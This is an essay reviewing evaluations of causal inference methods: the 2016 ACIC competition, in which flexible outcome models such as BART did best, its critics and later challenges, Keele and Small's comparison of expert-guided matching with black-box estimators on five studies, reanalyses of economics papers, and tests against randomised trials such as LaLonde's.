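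The organisers invented the treatment and the outcome. A computer drew random formulas such as

$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_3(x_1)f_4(x_2),$$

where each piece could be a straight line, a curve or a step. Some formulas gave each child's probability of treatment, and others gave the child's outcome with and without it. The organisers therefore knew the true effect in every dataset. Ignorability held because treatment depended only on recorded covariates.

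The organisers varied how curved the formulas were, whether about 35% or 65% of the children got the treatment, and how much the effect differed between children. Every treated child had comparable untreated children, but in some settings certain untreated children resembled no treated child, which can lead a model to extrapolate. They also varied alignment, their term for how much the same terms affected both treatment and outcome. In high-alignment settings, each term in the treatment formula had about a 75% chance of also appearing in the outcome formula, compared with 25% in low-alignment settings. Only shared terms cause confounding, so if age affects treatment in a straight line but affects the outcome through both age and age squared, adjusting for age alone removes the bias.

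These features could combine in 216 ways. The organisers discarded combinations they considered trivial or redundant, kept 77, and generated 100 datasets from each. Contestants had to estimate the average effect on the treated children, and the main score was the root mean squared error,

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{7700}\sum_{i=1}^{7700}\left(\frac{\hat\tau_i - \tau_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2},$$

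where $\hat\tau_i$ is the estimate for dataset $i$, $\tau_i$ the true effect and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of the outcome. Squaring makes one large mistake count for more than several small ones. The median true effect was 0.68 standard deviations.

### Flexible outcome models did best

Four of the black-box entries stood out: BART, Super Learner with targeted maximum likelihood (TMLE), calCause and h2o. All four fitted a flexible model to the outcome, and BART did so without modelling treatment. The program calCause used whichever of two flexible methods predicted untreated outcomes better, and h2o combined several learners, including neural networks.

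The next group included three entries with flexible models of treatment but less attention to the outcome. Hernán explains that relying on treatment prediction was a handicap because some covariates predict treatment but don't affect the outcome. These aren't confounders, so adjusting for them removes no bias and makes the estimate less precise.

The six entries with the largest errors were two versions of ordinary linear regression and four standard commands for weighting, matching and regression from the statistics package Stata. But most of the black-box methods had an average bias and RMSE of about 0.05 standard deviations or less, which is small compared with an effect of 0.68.

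On the 20 do-it-yourself datasets, two entries from John Lockwood of the Educational Testing Service beat all the others, including the black boxes. Lockwood used boosted regression trees with up to three-way interactions to model both treatment and outcome, then adjusted the weights on the untreated children until the two groups had exactly the same average on every covariate and on the predicted outcome. The best black boxes came next, followed by other do-it-yourself entries that fitted treatment or outcome flexibly. Lockwood's lead is therefore no evidence against flexible methods, and Dorie and colleagues were reluctant to draw firm conclusions about rankings from 20 datasets.

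### Accurate estimates with overconfident intervals

BART's 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 82% of the time, so they missed it more than three times as often as they should have. After the contest, the organisers combined features of the leading entries to see what would help.

| Method | Coverage | Change in interval length |
|---|---|---|
| BART as submitted | about 82% | |
| BART with the propensity score as a covariate | a little over 90% | none |
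| BART with the TMLE correction | close to 95% | about 50% longer |
| Super Learner with TMLE as submitted | about 83% | |
| The same, with BART added to its library | about 92% | hardly any |

Nine of the methods, counting these later versions, had coverage below 75%. The point estimates from h2o were among the best, but its intervals averaged 6.1 standard deviations in length, too wide to be useful for an effect of 0.68.

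Nicole Carnegie, a statistician who had submitted a version of BART, later tested the corrections together. According to the organisers' rejoinder, a BART that combined several independent runs, the propensity score and symmetric intervals had coverage of 91.9%. Adding TMLE, the correction that looked best in the table, to this already well-configured BART raised coverage only to 92.7%. It also increased the RMSE from 0.016 to 0.022 and widened the intervals from 0.04 to 0.07.

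### Could anyone have predicted the winner?

An analyst with one dataset wants to know which method suits it. The organisers broke down the variation in the size of the methods' errors across all the datasets, measured on a logarithmic scale. About 37% arose because some methods were better on average, 5% because some settings were harder, and 4% because particular methods suited particular settings. The other 54% was variation between datasets generated in the same way, much of it presumably due to chance.

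The small third figure means that the methods that did well did so in nearly every setting. By far the most important feature of a method was a flexible outcome model, which on average cut the error to roughly a seventh. Properties that an analyst could measure in real data, such as how well a straight line fits, rarely explained more than 10% of the variation in any one method's errors. For the best methods, even knowing the true formulas hardly helped to explain that variation.

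Gruber and van der Laan (2019), in *Comment on "Automated Versus Do-It-Yourself Methods for Causal Inference"*, took this unpredictability as support for their approach, which uses the data to choose from a library of methods. The organisers worried in reply that this could become a modern "kitchen sink". Gruber and van der Laan had left BART out of their original library, so their ensemble could not choose it.

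The competition gives only limited support to the advice to use a flexible outcome model everywhere, because every dataset had the same 4,802 children and 58 covariates. The organisers mention this limit only briefly. The contest did not test small samples, and flexible methods struggled with 200 patients in Naimi and colleagues' simulations.

### "Do-it-yourself" did not mean expert

The competition did not test subject knowledge, so its results do not show that machines beat it, although the title of the competition report suggests a contest between people and machines. *Causal Inference Competitions* (Karavani, El-Hay and colleagues, 2019) points out that the organisers had masked the covariates, so contestants did not know what the columns meant. Do-it-yourself analysts could use their judgement to plot the data, try transformations and reject models that fitted badly, but they could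 not apply any knowledge of children, because they had no way of knowing which column was, say, the mother's age. One entry, which Lockwood called "Ad Hoc", included "unmentionable and unreplicable incantations" meant to improve the fit.

Labels would hardly have helped anyway, because the outcomes came from random formulas. A paediatrician's knowledge of how a mother's health affects her child's IQ, for example, would not have applied. The organisers had considered how to test subject knowledge, but they would have had to either invent some science for contestants to guess at or build in a real theory, which would have favoured teams that knew it.

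The black boxes also contained human decisions. According to the rejoinder, Gruber and van der Laan added squared and two-category versions of the continuous covariates before the algorithm started, and tried to screen out covariates that affected only treatment. These choices came from general statistical experience, which the do-it-yourself contestants also relied on. The two parts of the contest differed mainly in whether the analyst had seen the data before choosing a method.

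The choice of settings also favoured flexible methods. The organisers wanted cases in which the simplest methods fail, and the outcome formula was linear in only six of the 77 settings. In roughly 40% of the settings, it could contain jumps and kinks, which suit tree-based methods. The results therefore show that flexible outcome models win when relationships are complicated and all the confounders are present. The contest could not measure how often real relationships are that complicated, because the organisers chose the mix of settings.

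### Spherical cows

*Statistical Science* published the competition report in 2019 with comments and the organisers' rejoinder. Hernán compared a researcher who looks to such contests for advice to a farmer who asks a university how to get more milk from his cows. A theoretician replies with a solution that works only for a spherical cow in a vacuum.

Hernán did not blame the organisers for this. No method can detect a missing confounder or a harmful covariate from the data, so he concluded that contests have to start from ideal conditions and can provide only limited guidance to people working in less ideal ones. He also wanted future contests to include treatments that change over time, such as a dose that a doctor adjusts in response to earlier results, and expected many of the 2016 methods to fail on these.

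Dorie and colleagues answered that several widely used methods had done badly even under ideal conditions, which they took as a reason to rethink the methods. This is a convincing argument for ruling methods out, because a method that misses the effect when every confounder is in the data deserves no more trust when one is missing. But the competition tested weak versions of the approaches that failed. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, including Hill, reran the contest with a language model in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026). They describe six of the black-box entries as naive or older methods and call them "historical strawmen". A careful regression analyst would have added curves and interactions, so the low ranking of the basic commands is little evidence of how such an analyst would have done.

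The organisers' second answer was that an expert can choose the covariates and then use them in any of the winning methods, so the results do not count against expertise. The competition did not test whether experts can improve the estimate further by specifying which covariates matter most, because no contestant had the information to try.

They added in passing that subject expertise "is sometimes wrong". The published diagrams that Ding and Miratrix criticised are examples of this, but such errors are a reason to include experts in the testing.

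The organisers were more hopeful than Hernán about contests that violate the assumptions. A contest could let entrants choose the group for which they estimate an effect and penalise them for choosing an easy one. It could also hide a confounder and score entrants on whether their stated range of possible effects allowed for it. Hernán is right that nobody could recover the true effect with the confounder hidden, but such a contest could still reward analysts who acknowledged their uncertainty.

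### Would hidden bias change the ranking?

Zhao, Keele and Small asked whether the winning methods would also succeed in practice, though they did not generally question the results. Zhao had entered the contest himself, with one of the methods that concentrated on treatment. Dorie and colleagues agreed with the three that hidden bias is often the larger problem, and called it odd that most research in the field still assumes there is none. They suspected that academic incentives were partly responsible.

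In the blog post *Automated Predictive Evaluation of Causal Inference Competitions*, the statistician Yuling Yao defends the competition better than its organisers did. Yao argues that a missing confounder gives every method the same hidden error, so the ranking should stay the same.

The argument is sound for methods that adjust for the same covariates in full, though less so for those that select covariates, since they may select different ones. But it also helps the critics. Suppose one method has a typical error of 0.02 and another 0.05, and a missing confounder adds a bias of 0.3 to both. Their total errors are then

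$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.02^2} \approx 0.301 \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.304.$$

The first method is still ahead, but nobody would care. Its intervals, perhaps 0.04 wide, would almost never contain the truth.

Zhao, Keele and Small also compared simulations to test-tube experiments and asked for the equivalent of tests on living subjects, in which an observational estimate is compared with the result of a randomised trial of the same treatment. The organisers replied that when the two disagree, it can be impossible to tell whether a confounder was missing or the model was wrong. Studies designed to guarantee ignorability tend to involve unusual groups, such as student volunteers, and outcomes measured over a short time. Each such study also provides only one example, whereas the contest had 77 settings.

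The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A simulation isolates misspecification bias but doesn't measure the size of hidden bias, while a comparison with a trial includes every source of error but can't easily separate them. The simulation is therefore more useful for choosing between BART and linear regression, but deciding whether to believe either one requires the trial.

### A contest to predict a trial

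Karavani and colleagues, whose IBM team had entered calCause, proposed a contest in which subject knowledge could help entrants. They took the idea from biology, where teams predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published.

In their version, a neutral body would collect randomised trials that were about to report. Teams would get a description of each trial and access to observational data, such as medical records, for a limited time. They would decide which patients to include, ask experts what causes what, choose the covariates and estimate the effect. Independent assessors would then compare the estimates with the trial results, which the teams would not have seen. Teams would submit each step separately, so that the organisers could combine one team's covariates with another's algorithm.

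That last detail would let researchers test whether expert-chosen covariates improve a black box, and whether a black box improves on the experts' own analysis. The main drawback, as Karavani and colleagues acknowledge, is that there would be only a handful of trials at any time. With so few, a team could win by luck. The organisers of the 2016 contest called the proposal admirable and hoped somebody would take it on.

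Jensen (2019), in *Strengthening Empirical Evaluation of Causal Inference Methods*, also called for broader testing, but the later challenges in the series used only simulated data.

### The later challenges

The 2017 competition again masked the covariates. It added "targeted selection", in which a person's chance of treatment depends on how well they are expected to do without it, as when doctors treat the patients they are most worried about. The 2018 competition added missing outcomes and datasets of different sizes. Dorie and colleagues wrote that BART was a top performer in both competitions that followed theirs, although neither competition's results had been published at the time. The 2018 result is weak evidence. Karavani and colleagues, who helped organise that competition, say that few people took part and many did not describe their methods, so it allowed no meaningful conclusions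 about the new features.

In 2022 the policy research firm Mathematica ran the challenge. *Welcome to the American Causal Inference Conference 2022 Data Challenge* (2022) announced thousands of datasets made to look like policy evaluations, with hidden effects for contestants to estimate. *A General Bayesian Nonparametric Approach for Estimating Population-Level and Conditional Causal Effects* (2025) reports that methods based on trees did best, and that intervals from a statistical model were generally better than those from repeatedly resampling the data. These results agree with those from 2016, which came from a different kind of data, although the organisers had again written the formulas.

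The challenge returned in 2026 after what its official page calls a "multiyear hiatus" (ACIC, 2026), and this time the data imitated randomised trials. Perrett, Deshpande and Hill (2026), in *More Treatments More Problems*, explain that machine learning methods now do quite well at estimating the effect of a single treatment from observational data like that used in earlier challenges, which included all the confounders. They wanted a harder estimation problem, so they chose trials with five arms, one receiving no intervention and four receiving different treatments. Random assignment removed selection bias, so that any errors would come from estimating several effects at once.

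The difficulty is that regularisation often pulls estimates towards a common average. Suppose the four treatments have true effects of 0.2, −0.8, 0 and 0, which average −0.15. A method that moves each estimate 60% of the way to the average would report the first effect as

$$0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times (-0.15) = -0.01,$$

so a helpful treatment would appear slightly harmful. One of the three patterns of effects in the challenge, with one positive effect, one negative and two of zero, was there to provoke this mistake. In another pattern only one treatment worked, and in the third all four did.

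The organisers crossed these patterns with six families of outcome formulas and generated 500 datasets for each combination, or 9,000 in total, each with 1,000 people and 40 covariates. Contestants had three months to estimate the effects and say which treatment was best, both overall and for particular people. Unlike the black-box contestants of 2016, they could see the data and could have looked for patterns across datasets, so the organisers varied the effect sizes, drew the formulas at random and scrambled the treatment labels.

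The challenge was also meant to test how far an outcome model with the wrong functional form can distort the results of a randomised trial, a question statisticians still debate. Perrett, Deshpande and Hill describe the design but not how the entrants performed, and no ranking seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The results will have little bearing on how to choose confounders, because a randomised trial has none.

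### Simulated data as evidence

Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept most of the complaints about simulated data but argue that the field needs it. No real dataset contains both potential outcomes for the same person, and trials are too expensive and too few to cover every situation. They think the problem is how researchers use simulations.

They describe two sources of bias. Researchers design simulations expecting a certain method to win, often their own, and they can include only features they know how to model. The 2016 competition addressed the first problem well, because the designers didn't know what the contestants would submit, but it didn't address the second. Poinsot and colleagues consider datasets of this type, with real covariates and simulated outcomes, to be open to the same biases as fully simulated ones.

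Small changes to a benchmark can reorder the methods. Alicia Curth and colleagues took a popular benchmark that Hill had built in 2011, kept the covariates, and changed the outcome formulas to make the treatment effect linear. The ranking of methods shifted significantly. This seems to contradict the 2016 finding that good methods were good nearly everywhere. A likely explanation is that most of the variation in 2016 was between flexible and inflexible methods. The differences among flexible methods are much smaller, so a change of formula can easily reverse their ranking.

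Making the data look more realistic does not necessarily help. RealCause, a widely used tool, trains a model on real data and then generates new datasets with a known effect. Poinsot and colleagues reproduced the published error of 0.17 in RealCause's average effect, whose true value was 4.02. When they changed only the random seed, the error averaged 0.38 over 20 seeds and reached 1.77. Across 100 versions of the input data, it averaged 0.95 and reached 9.45. The method that looked best under one seed could be among the worst under another.

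They recommend more variety, including randomly generated causal models of the kind Rudolph and colleagues used, and deliberate tests of what happens when a method's assumptions fail. Such tests partly answer Hernán's objection. Researchers can't use a simulation with a missing confounder to measure the hidden bias in their own data, but they can use it to see how quickly each method's estimates get worse as that bias grows.

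Researchers still use the 2016 datasets. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) tests a new version of the Bayesian causal forest on 200 of them, and *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) compares an AI agent with the original contest's methods on 231. Such comparisons are convenient, but they lack the contest's main safeguard, which was that black-box contestants had to commit to a program before seeing the data. Anyone developing a method now can look up the true effects and keep adjusting the method until it outperforms the others.

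## Expert-guided matching and black boxes compared on five studies

Keele and Small used five real studies to examine whether subject-matter experts can improve an estimate by saying which covariates matter most, a question the 2016 competition could not answer. In all five, the investigators had already identified the most important covariates and used matching, which lets an expert influence the analysis in several ways.

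### How experts steer a match

A matching program first computes a distance between every treated unit and every untreated one. The distance may be the gap between their propensity scores or a combination of the gaps on all the covariates, each scaled by how much that covariate normally varies. The program then finds the pairs with the smallest total distance. Without further instructions, the distance formula determines how many years' difference in age count the same as a one-point difference on a coma scale, though a doctor may be able to set that trade-off better.

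Rosenbaum (2020) demonstrates the main matching tools in *Modern Algorithms for Matching in Observational Studies* with a study of whether a common class of antidepressants lowers bone density in adolescents. A US health survey included 49 young people who took the drugs and 6,435 who did not, and Rosenbaum matched each user to ten non-users. Girls who took the drugs were older than other girls, while boys who took them were younger than other boys. A regression that includes age and sex only as separate terms makes one adjustment for average age, so it can't make the comparison girls older and the comparison boys younger at the same time.

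Exact matching allows only pairs that agree on a covariate, and Rosenbaum used it for sex. Near-exact matching makes as many such pairs as possible and lets the rest differ. Rosenbaum used it for missing values of body mass index, which an algorithm would probably have ignored. Only 13 of the 6,484 young people had no recorded index, but two of them were among the 49 drug users. Depression sometimes goes with eating disorders, so the missing values might have been informative. The match put all 11 non-users with a missing index into the groups of those two users, and Rosenbaum could then check that leaving both groups out made little difference.

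A caliper limits how much paired people can differ, for instance to two years in age. Fine balance requires only that the two groups have the same overall mix, regardless of who is paired with whom. Rosenbaum divided the young people into 24 categories by age, sex and cotinine, a trace of tobacco in the blood. Five drug users were girls aged 12 to 16 with medium cotinine, so perfect balance required 50 non-users in that category, and the program found 49. *One-shot variable-ratio matching with fine balance* (2025) extends fine balance to matches in which some treated patients have more partners than others, which lets researchers keep more of the untreated patients.

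Genetic matching adjusts the distance by trying many sets of weights for the covariates and keeping those that produce better balance, as scored by a rule called a loss function. Experts can rewrite this rule so that the method compares candidate matches on the high-priority covariates first and uses the others only to break ties.

Integer programming gives experts the most control. Let $d_{tc}$ be the distance between treated unit $t$ and untreated unit $c$, and let $m_{tc}$ be 1 if the program pairs them and 0 if it doesn't. With $n$ pairs and a priority covariate $x$, the program solves

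$$\min \sum_{t,c} d_{tc}\,m_{tc} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t,c} m_{tc}\,(x_t - x_c)\right| \le \delta,$$

along with the requirement that nobody belongs to more than one pair. The expert chooses $\delta$, the largest acceptable gap between the two groups' averages. Adding the same constraint for $x^2$ makes the spread of the covariate similar as well, which matters if, say, the very old are at much higher risk than everyone else.

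### The price of a priority

Every constraint rules out some matches, so adding one can increase the smallest possible total distance but never reduce it. Suppose a treated patient is 70 years old with a blood pressure of 150. One untreated patient is also 70 but has a blood pressure of 120, and another is 66 with a blood pressure of 148. An expert who requires an exact match on age must choose the first, whose blood pressure is 30 points lower than the treated patient's.

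Keele and Small explain that this does little harm when the other covariates are already well balanced, because a slightly larger imbalance on them is still too small to matter. When they are not, the expert accepts a known imbalance on one covariate to remove it from another. This helps only if the expert is right about which covariate has more influence on treatment and outcome.

Experts who keep revising a match could also push it, knowingly or not, toward the answer they expect. Rubin's rule guards against this by keeping the outcomes hidden until the design is final. Rosenbaum went through several versions of the bone density match, each correcting a flaw in the one before, without looking at anyone's bone density. Since he could not choose a version for its result, trying several did not bias the answer. Under the rule, a researcher who has accepted a match and seen the outcomes may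 not revise it.

Nobody can fit an outcome model under this rule, because fitting one requires the outcomes. The drawback is that matching doesn't use information about which covariates predict the outcome, and that information can often make the estimate more precise.

### The five reanalyses

Keele and Small published their plan in advance, naming the five studies. They kept the original matched estimates as benchmarks and gave the same covariates to three black boxes. These were BART; generalised random forests, a broader family that includes the causal forest; and a Super Learner that combined ordinary regression, LASSO and random forests. They ran all three close to their default settings and used them to estimate the effect on the treated.

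The researchers used three black boxes to help find the cause of any disagreement with the expert-guided match. If all three differed from the match, the likely reason would be the experts' priorities, and the researchers could test this by matching again without those priorities. If only one differed, the reason would more likely be some feature of that program.

The published plan kept them from quietly dropping a study that came out badly, but the choice of studies was still not neutral, since Keele was an author of three of the five and the original results were already known. The black boxes also had expert help. Experts had chosen their covariates, and in one study the black boxes also received an indicator for each election year, to imitate the experts' match on year. The comparison therefore tests only the weak claims, about whether expert guidance adds anything once the covariates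 are fixed.

| Estimated effect | Expert-guided match | BART | Super Learner | Random forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart catheter: deaths per 100 patients | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Heart catheter: days in hospital | 1.25 | 1.4 | 2.01 | 2.93 |
| Heart catheter: cost in dollars | 9,927 | 10,496 | 12,985 | 14,986 |
| Black candidate: turnout in general elections, points | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
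| Black candidate: turnout in runoffs, points | 5.1 | 4.6 | −2.2 | −0.2 |
| Black candidate: turnout in selected runoffs, points | 3.0 | 5.4 | −9.7 | 0.8 |
| Antibiotic protocol: 72-hour treatment measure, points | 11.2 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Antibiotic protocol: starting antibiotics, points | 20.2 | 29 | 22 | 21.5 |
| Earthquake: trauma score | 18.4 | 28.6 | 25.5 | 28.3 |
| Surgery: prolonged stays, points | 9.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
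| Surgery: deaths per 100 patients | −0.7 | −1.0 | −2.3 | −1.8 |
| Surgery: days in hospital | 3.7 | 3.35 | 3.55 | 3.64 |

The first study used the records of 5,735 critically ill adults that Karim and Fu also analysed. A panel of clinicians had picked the eight covariates that mattered most, including age, coma score and a score for acute illness, and the original investigators had changed the loss function in genetic matching to favour them. In all four methods' estimates, the catheter was associated with about four or five more deaths per 100 patients within six months. The estimates of extra cost differed more, with the random forests' estimate 50% higher than the one from genetic matching.

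The match was also much less precise. Its 95% interval for the cost ran from 3,197 to 16,656 dollars, more than twice the width of BART's. For days in hospital, the intervals from matching and BART included zero, while those from the other two methods did not. The Super Learner result alone would therefore support the conclusion that the catheter prolongs stays, but the match would not.

The investigators in the Louisiana study tested whether more African Americans vote when a Black candidate runs for mayor. They matched towns only if their shares of African American residents were within a tenth of a percentage point and their elections were within two years of each other. Few towns with and without Black candidates were that similar, so the investigators kept only 394 of the 1,006 general elections and 54 of the 187 runoffs. For the runoffs, the methods disagreed about whether turnout rose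 or fell, though all the intervals included zero.

In the antibiotics study, 505 critically ill children were treated under a protocol that uses a blood test to guide prescribing. The investigators matched them exactly on 26 diagnoses and balanced the whole distribution of age and severity. Three of the methods gave similar estimates for starting antibiotics, but BART's estimate was nine points larger than the one from matching. Keele and Small suspect that BART put more weight on some overall pattern in the outcome, but they did not test this.

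BART could not run on the full surgery study, which had 351,850 elderly patients in more than 450 hospitals, because it needed more memory than the secure computer had. The same computer had handled the original match. Keele and Small therefore used only the 26,504 patients with dementia and stopped matching on hospital, which had been one of the investigators' priorities. Even in this smaller group, the Super Learner's estimate of the deaths prevented by surgery was more than three times the estimate from matching, and the two intervals did not overlap.

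### The earthquake

The clearest disagreement came from a study of the 2010 earthquake in Chile. A national survey interviewed the same people before and after the earthquake, so the investigators could compare residents of the damaged areas with similar people who lived too far away to be affected. They used 46 covariates. They matched exactly on sex, age group and membership of an indigenous group, required fine balance on scales of health and housing quality, and balanced the distribution of income. The outcome was a 17-question scale of post-traumatic stress.

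The match gave an effect of 18.4 points, with an interval from 17 to 19. The black boxes gave estimates from 25.5 to 28.6, and none of their intervals extended as low as 19. As planned, Keele and Small then matched the data again without the experts' constraints. The estimate rose to 29.3, slightly above all three black-box estimates. They concluded that the experts' priorities had caused the gap, but said they did not know which estimate was closer to the truth.

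Their diagnosis is plausible but not certain, because the second match also changed who was in the study. The original match had 2,520 pairs and left out 232 of the 2,752 affected residents. The new one had 3,842 people, or 1,921 pairs if everyone had one partner, and so would have left out about 830. If the earthquake harmed some people more than others, part of the rise could come from this change in who was studied.

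This is the one study in which expert guidance clearly changed the answer, and we can't tell from the data whether the new answer is better. If health and housing before the earthquake were the main confounders, the tighter balance on them probably brought the estimate closer to the truth, but the unconstrained match was better if the constraints worsened the balance on something more important. A trauma researcher could argue for either view.

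### Were the results "nearly identical"?

Keele and Small conclude that the two approaches "mostly produce nearly identical results". That is fair for turnout in general elections, days in hospital after surgery and the catheter's effect on deaths. It is generous as a summary of the whole table, because for seven of the twelve outcomes at least one black-box estimate differed from the matching estimate by more than 40%.

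Their main standard was whether the intervals overlapped, which is easy to meet when intervals are wide. It is also too lenient here because all the methods analysed the same data. Methods applied to largely the same patients share much of their sampling error, so their estimates should agree more closely than those from separate studies, whose sampling errors are independent.

The black boxes also disagreed with each other. On the catheter's cost and on turnout in runoffs, BART's estimate was closer to the matching estimate than to those of the other black boxes. The choice of black box could therefore matter as much as the decision to use one.

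Even where the methods agree, they could all be wrong, because none of them can reduce hidden bias. Keele and Small also had no true value to compare their estimates with, which they call the main weakness of the design. Agreement shows only that an estimate doesn't depend much on how the analyst adjusted for the recorded covariates.

Trimming makes even disagreement hard to interpret. BART estimated the effect for all 1,006 general elections, while the match estimated it for only the 394 that had a close counterpart. Because the estimates are for different sets of towns, they can differ even if both are right, and agreement wouldn't rule out an error in one of them.

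### Why the methods often agreed

Keele and Small assume that hidden bias is the same for every method. If misspecification bias were large, methods that model the data this differently should have given different answers, so they infer that this bias was small in these studies, or at least small enough for matching to handle. On this view, black boxes won the 2016 competition because its simulated data contained more misspecification bias than most real data do.

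The second half of that explanation has some support. Naghi and Wirths (2021), in *Finite Sample Evaluation of Causal Machine Learning Methods*, reran the competition's 77 settings with methods popular among economists. The machine learning methods consistently outperformed linear regression with interactions, and a version of BART performed best. But the tree-based methods did worse in the settings where every relationship was linear.

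The first half is harder to accept as stated. None of the five studies included a plain linear regression. Matching and BART can both handle curved relationships, so their estimates could agree even if the real relationships were curved. Measuring misspecification bias in real studies requires comparing a flexible method with a rigid one. The Chilean study is also a counterexample, since the methods used the same covariates and their estimates still differed by 7 to 10 points. Some of that gap may come from the people the match left out, but any remainder must come from how the methods adjusted, because chance is unlikely to explain gaps between such narrow intervals.

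### Running both

Keele and Small conclude that analysts should use whichever method they are most comfortable with, as long as it is flexible enough, just as a doctor might choose the more familiar of two equally good procedures. Matching has a practical advantage when a study has many outcomes, because researchers match once and then compare every outcome, whereas they have to run a black box again for each one.

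They also suggest using the two methods together. Experts would first build a match based on their priorities, and a black box would then analyse the same data. If the answers agreed, little more would be needed. Otherwise, the investigators would look for the priority that caused the difference and ask whether the conventional wisdom behind it was sound.

This is a sensible way to use both kinds of method, as long as the matching comes first. Running the black box first would reveal the outcomes and break the rule that protects the match. Even in the right order, researchers make any second match after seeing the results, as they did for Chile. A second match can help explain a disagreement, but it would be a mistake to replace the original estimate with it because somebody prefers the new number.

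Agreement doesn't settle the causal question, and Keele and Small don't seem to mean that it does when they write that "little else need be done." They end by arguing that the form of adjustment rarely makes an observational study convincing, and that careful design does more, for example through negative controls, which are tests for an effect where there should be none.

### Economics papers reanalysed

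Baiardi and Naghi (2020) provide the missing comparison with ordinary regression in an economics paper, *The Value Added of Machine Learning to Causal Inference*. They reanalysed influential papers whose data were public, using newer methods. For three of these papers, they used double machine learning with seven choices of learner, including LASSO, random forests, neural networks and combinations of these. The table shows the estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

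| Question | Countries | Original regression | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs favouring skilled industries, and growth | 63 | 0.035 (0.010) | 0.014 to 0.018 (0.010 to 0.013) |
| First-year corporate tax, and foreign investment | 61 | −0.100 (0.071) | −0.136 to −0.194 (0.074 to 0.091) |
| Plough farming, and women's employment | 142 | −9.2 (4.3) | −5.2 to −6.7 (4.7 to 6.0) |
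| The same, with an instrument | 160 | −28.5 (7.6) | −20.7 to −39.4 (14.2 to 29.8) |

The conclusion changed most clearly for tariffs. Nunn and Trefler had found that countries whose tariffs favoured industries with skilled workers later grew faster. In the reanalysis, the estimate fell by about half while its standard error hardly changed, and only the LASSO estimate remained statistically significant, at the loose 10% level. Baiardi and Naghi attribute the fall to curved relationships that the regression had missed. Nunn and Trefler had argued that much of the correlation arose because countries with good institutions tend to protect skilled industries, so the smaller estimate fits their account quite well. It doesn't show that tariffs have no effect, since the random forest estimate, for instance, was 0.015 with a standard error of 0.011, and its 95% interval includes the original 0.035.

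The change went the other way for corporate taxes. Djankov and colleagues had found that higher taxes were associated with less investment and fewer new businesses, but the result was no longer significant when they adjusted for all 12 covariates at once. Double machine learning mostly gave larger effects, and 42 of its 84 estimates were significant at the 10% level. In one of the LASSO fits, Baiardi and Naghi found nonlinear terms that predicted both taxes and the outcome, which is consistent with missed confounding. They also credit the method with dropping unimportant covariates, which can make an estimate more precise.

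Those 42 results are not separate pieces of evidence, though, because all 84 estimates come from applying seven learners to four outcomes and three measures of tax in the same 50 to 61 countries.

The reanalysis of the plough study gave two opposite results. Alesina and colleagues had found that fewer women work in countries whose people descend from plough farmers. With the fullest set of covariates, double machine learning made this effect smaller and no longer significant. But societies with less equal attitudes may have been more likely to adopt the plough, and no covariate measured those early attitudes. Alesina and colleagues had therefore also used an instrument, the suitability of the land for crops that benefit from ploughing. With the instrument, six of the seven learners gave a larger effect than the original, and five of the seven estimates were significant at the 10% level, though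 all were much less precise. Which result to believe depends on whether the instrument is sound, which is a question about farming and history. The reanalysis also added indicators for continents, so the change may not be entirely due to the learners.

Baiardi and Naghi reanalysed two more papers to look for differences in effect between groups. In the first, the arrival of Fox News raised the Republican vote share by about 0.65 percentage points on average, in line with the original study. A causal forest did not confirm the original finding that the effect differed between rural and urban towns, but it found a larger effect where employment had grown less. The second paper was a randomised trial of teacher training in China that had found no average effect on pupils' maths scores. The reanalysis also found no average effect, but it estimated that the training helped the fifth of pupils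 with the highest predicted benefit and harmed the fifth with the lowest. In the group that was helped, 4% of pupils had a teacher with a college degree, compared with 80% in the group that was harmed. The original researchers had already tested for and found the difference by teachers' education, but the differences by pupils' age, sex and anxiety about maths were new.

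## Tests against randomised trials

Nobody knew the right answer in any of these reanalyses, but a within-study comparison provides one. Researchers take a randomised trial, set aside its control group, and estimate the effect again by comparing the treated people with others who went untreated for reasons other than random assignment. If the method works, the new estimate should be close to the trial's.

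Keele, O'Neill and Grieve (2020), in *Comparing the Performance of Statistical Adjustment Methods By Recovering the Experimental Benchmark*, describe two versions of this test. Researchers can keep the trial's treated group and take untreated people from another source, such as a national survey, or they can take both groups from a population outside the trial in which some people got the same treatment without random assignment.

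The gap between the two estimates can have several sources:

$$\text{gap} = \text{hidden bias} + \text{misspecification bias} + \text{difference in question} + \text{noise in both studies}.$$

The two studies answer different questions if they measure the effect on different people, or of slightly different treatments. The organisers of the 2016 competition objected that a large gap between the studies' estimates doesn't reveal its cause, and that each comparison is only one example. A small gap may just mean that two large terms cancelled out. To learn more, researchers have to change the covariates, the study design or the fit, and see whether the gap narrows.

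A randomised trial can be too imprecise to be of much use as a benchmark. In Keele and Small's reanalysis of the heart catheter records, four methods estimated between 3.9 and 4.7 extra deaths per 100 patients. *So Many Choices*, a 2025 guide to adjustment methods, compares the same records with a later randomised trial, in which 68.4% of patients assigned to the catheter died before leaving hospital, compared with 65.7% of the others. The difference of 2.7 points had an interval from −3.1 to 8.5, so the trial is compatible with all four estimates and also with the catheter reducing deaths. The trial also counted deaths in hospital, while the records counted deaths within six months.

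### Job training, from 1986 to now

The economist Robert LaLonde published the best-known comparison with a randomised trial in 1986, and Imbens and Xu (2024) retell its history in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. The National Supported Work programme had offered up to 12 months of training to Americans with very poor job prospects. The men were former addicts, ex-offenders and high-school dropouts. In the trial, the programme raised men's average earnings in 1978 by $886 and women's by $851.

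LaLonde replaced the trial's controls with people from two national surveys and applied the regressions that economists used at the time. Many of the estimates of the training's effect were large and negative. The estimates varied widely with the regression formula, and tests of fit did little to identify the formulas that agreed with the trial. The men in the surveys were a poor comparison group because they had earned about $14,000 or $19,000 on average in 1975, depending on the survey, while the trainees had earned about $3,000.

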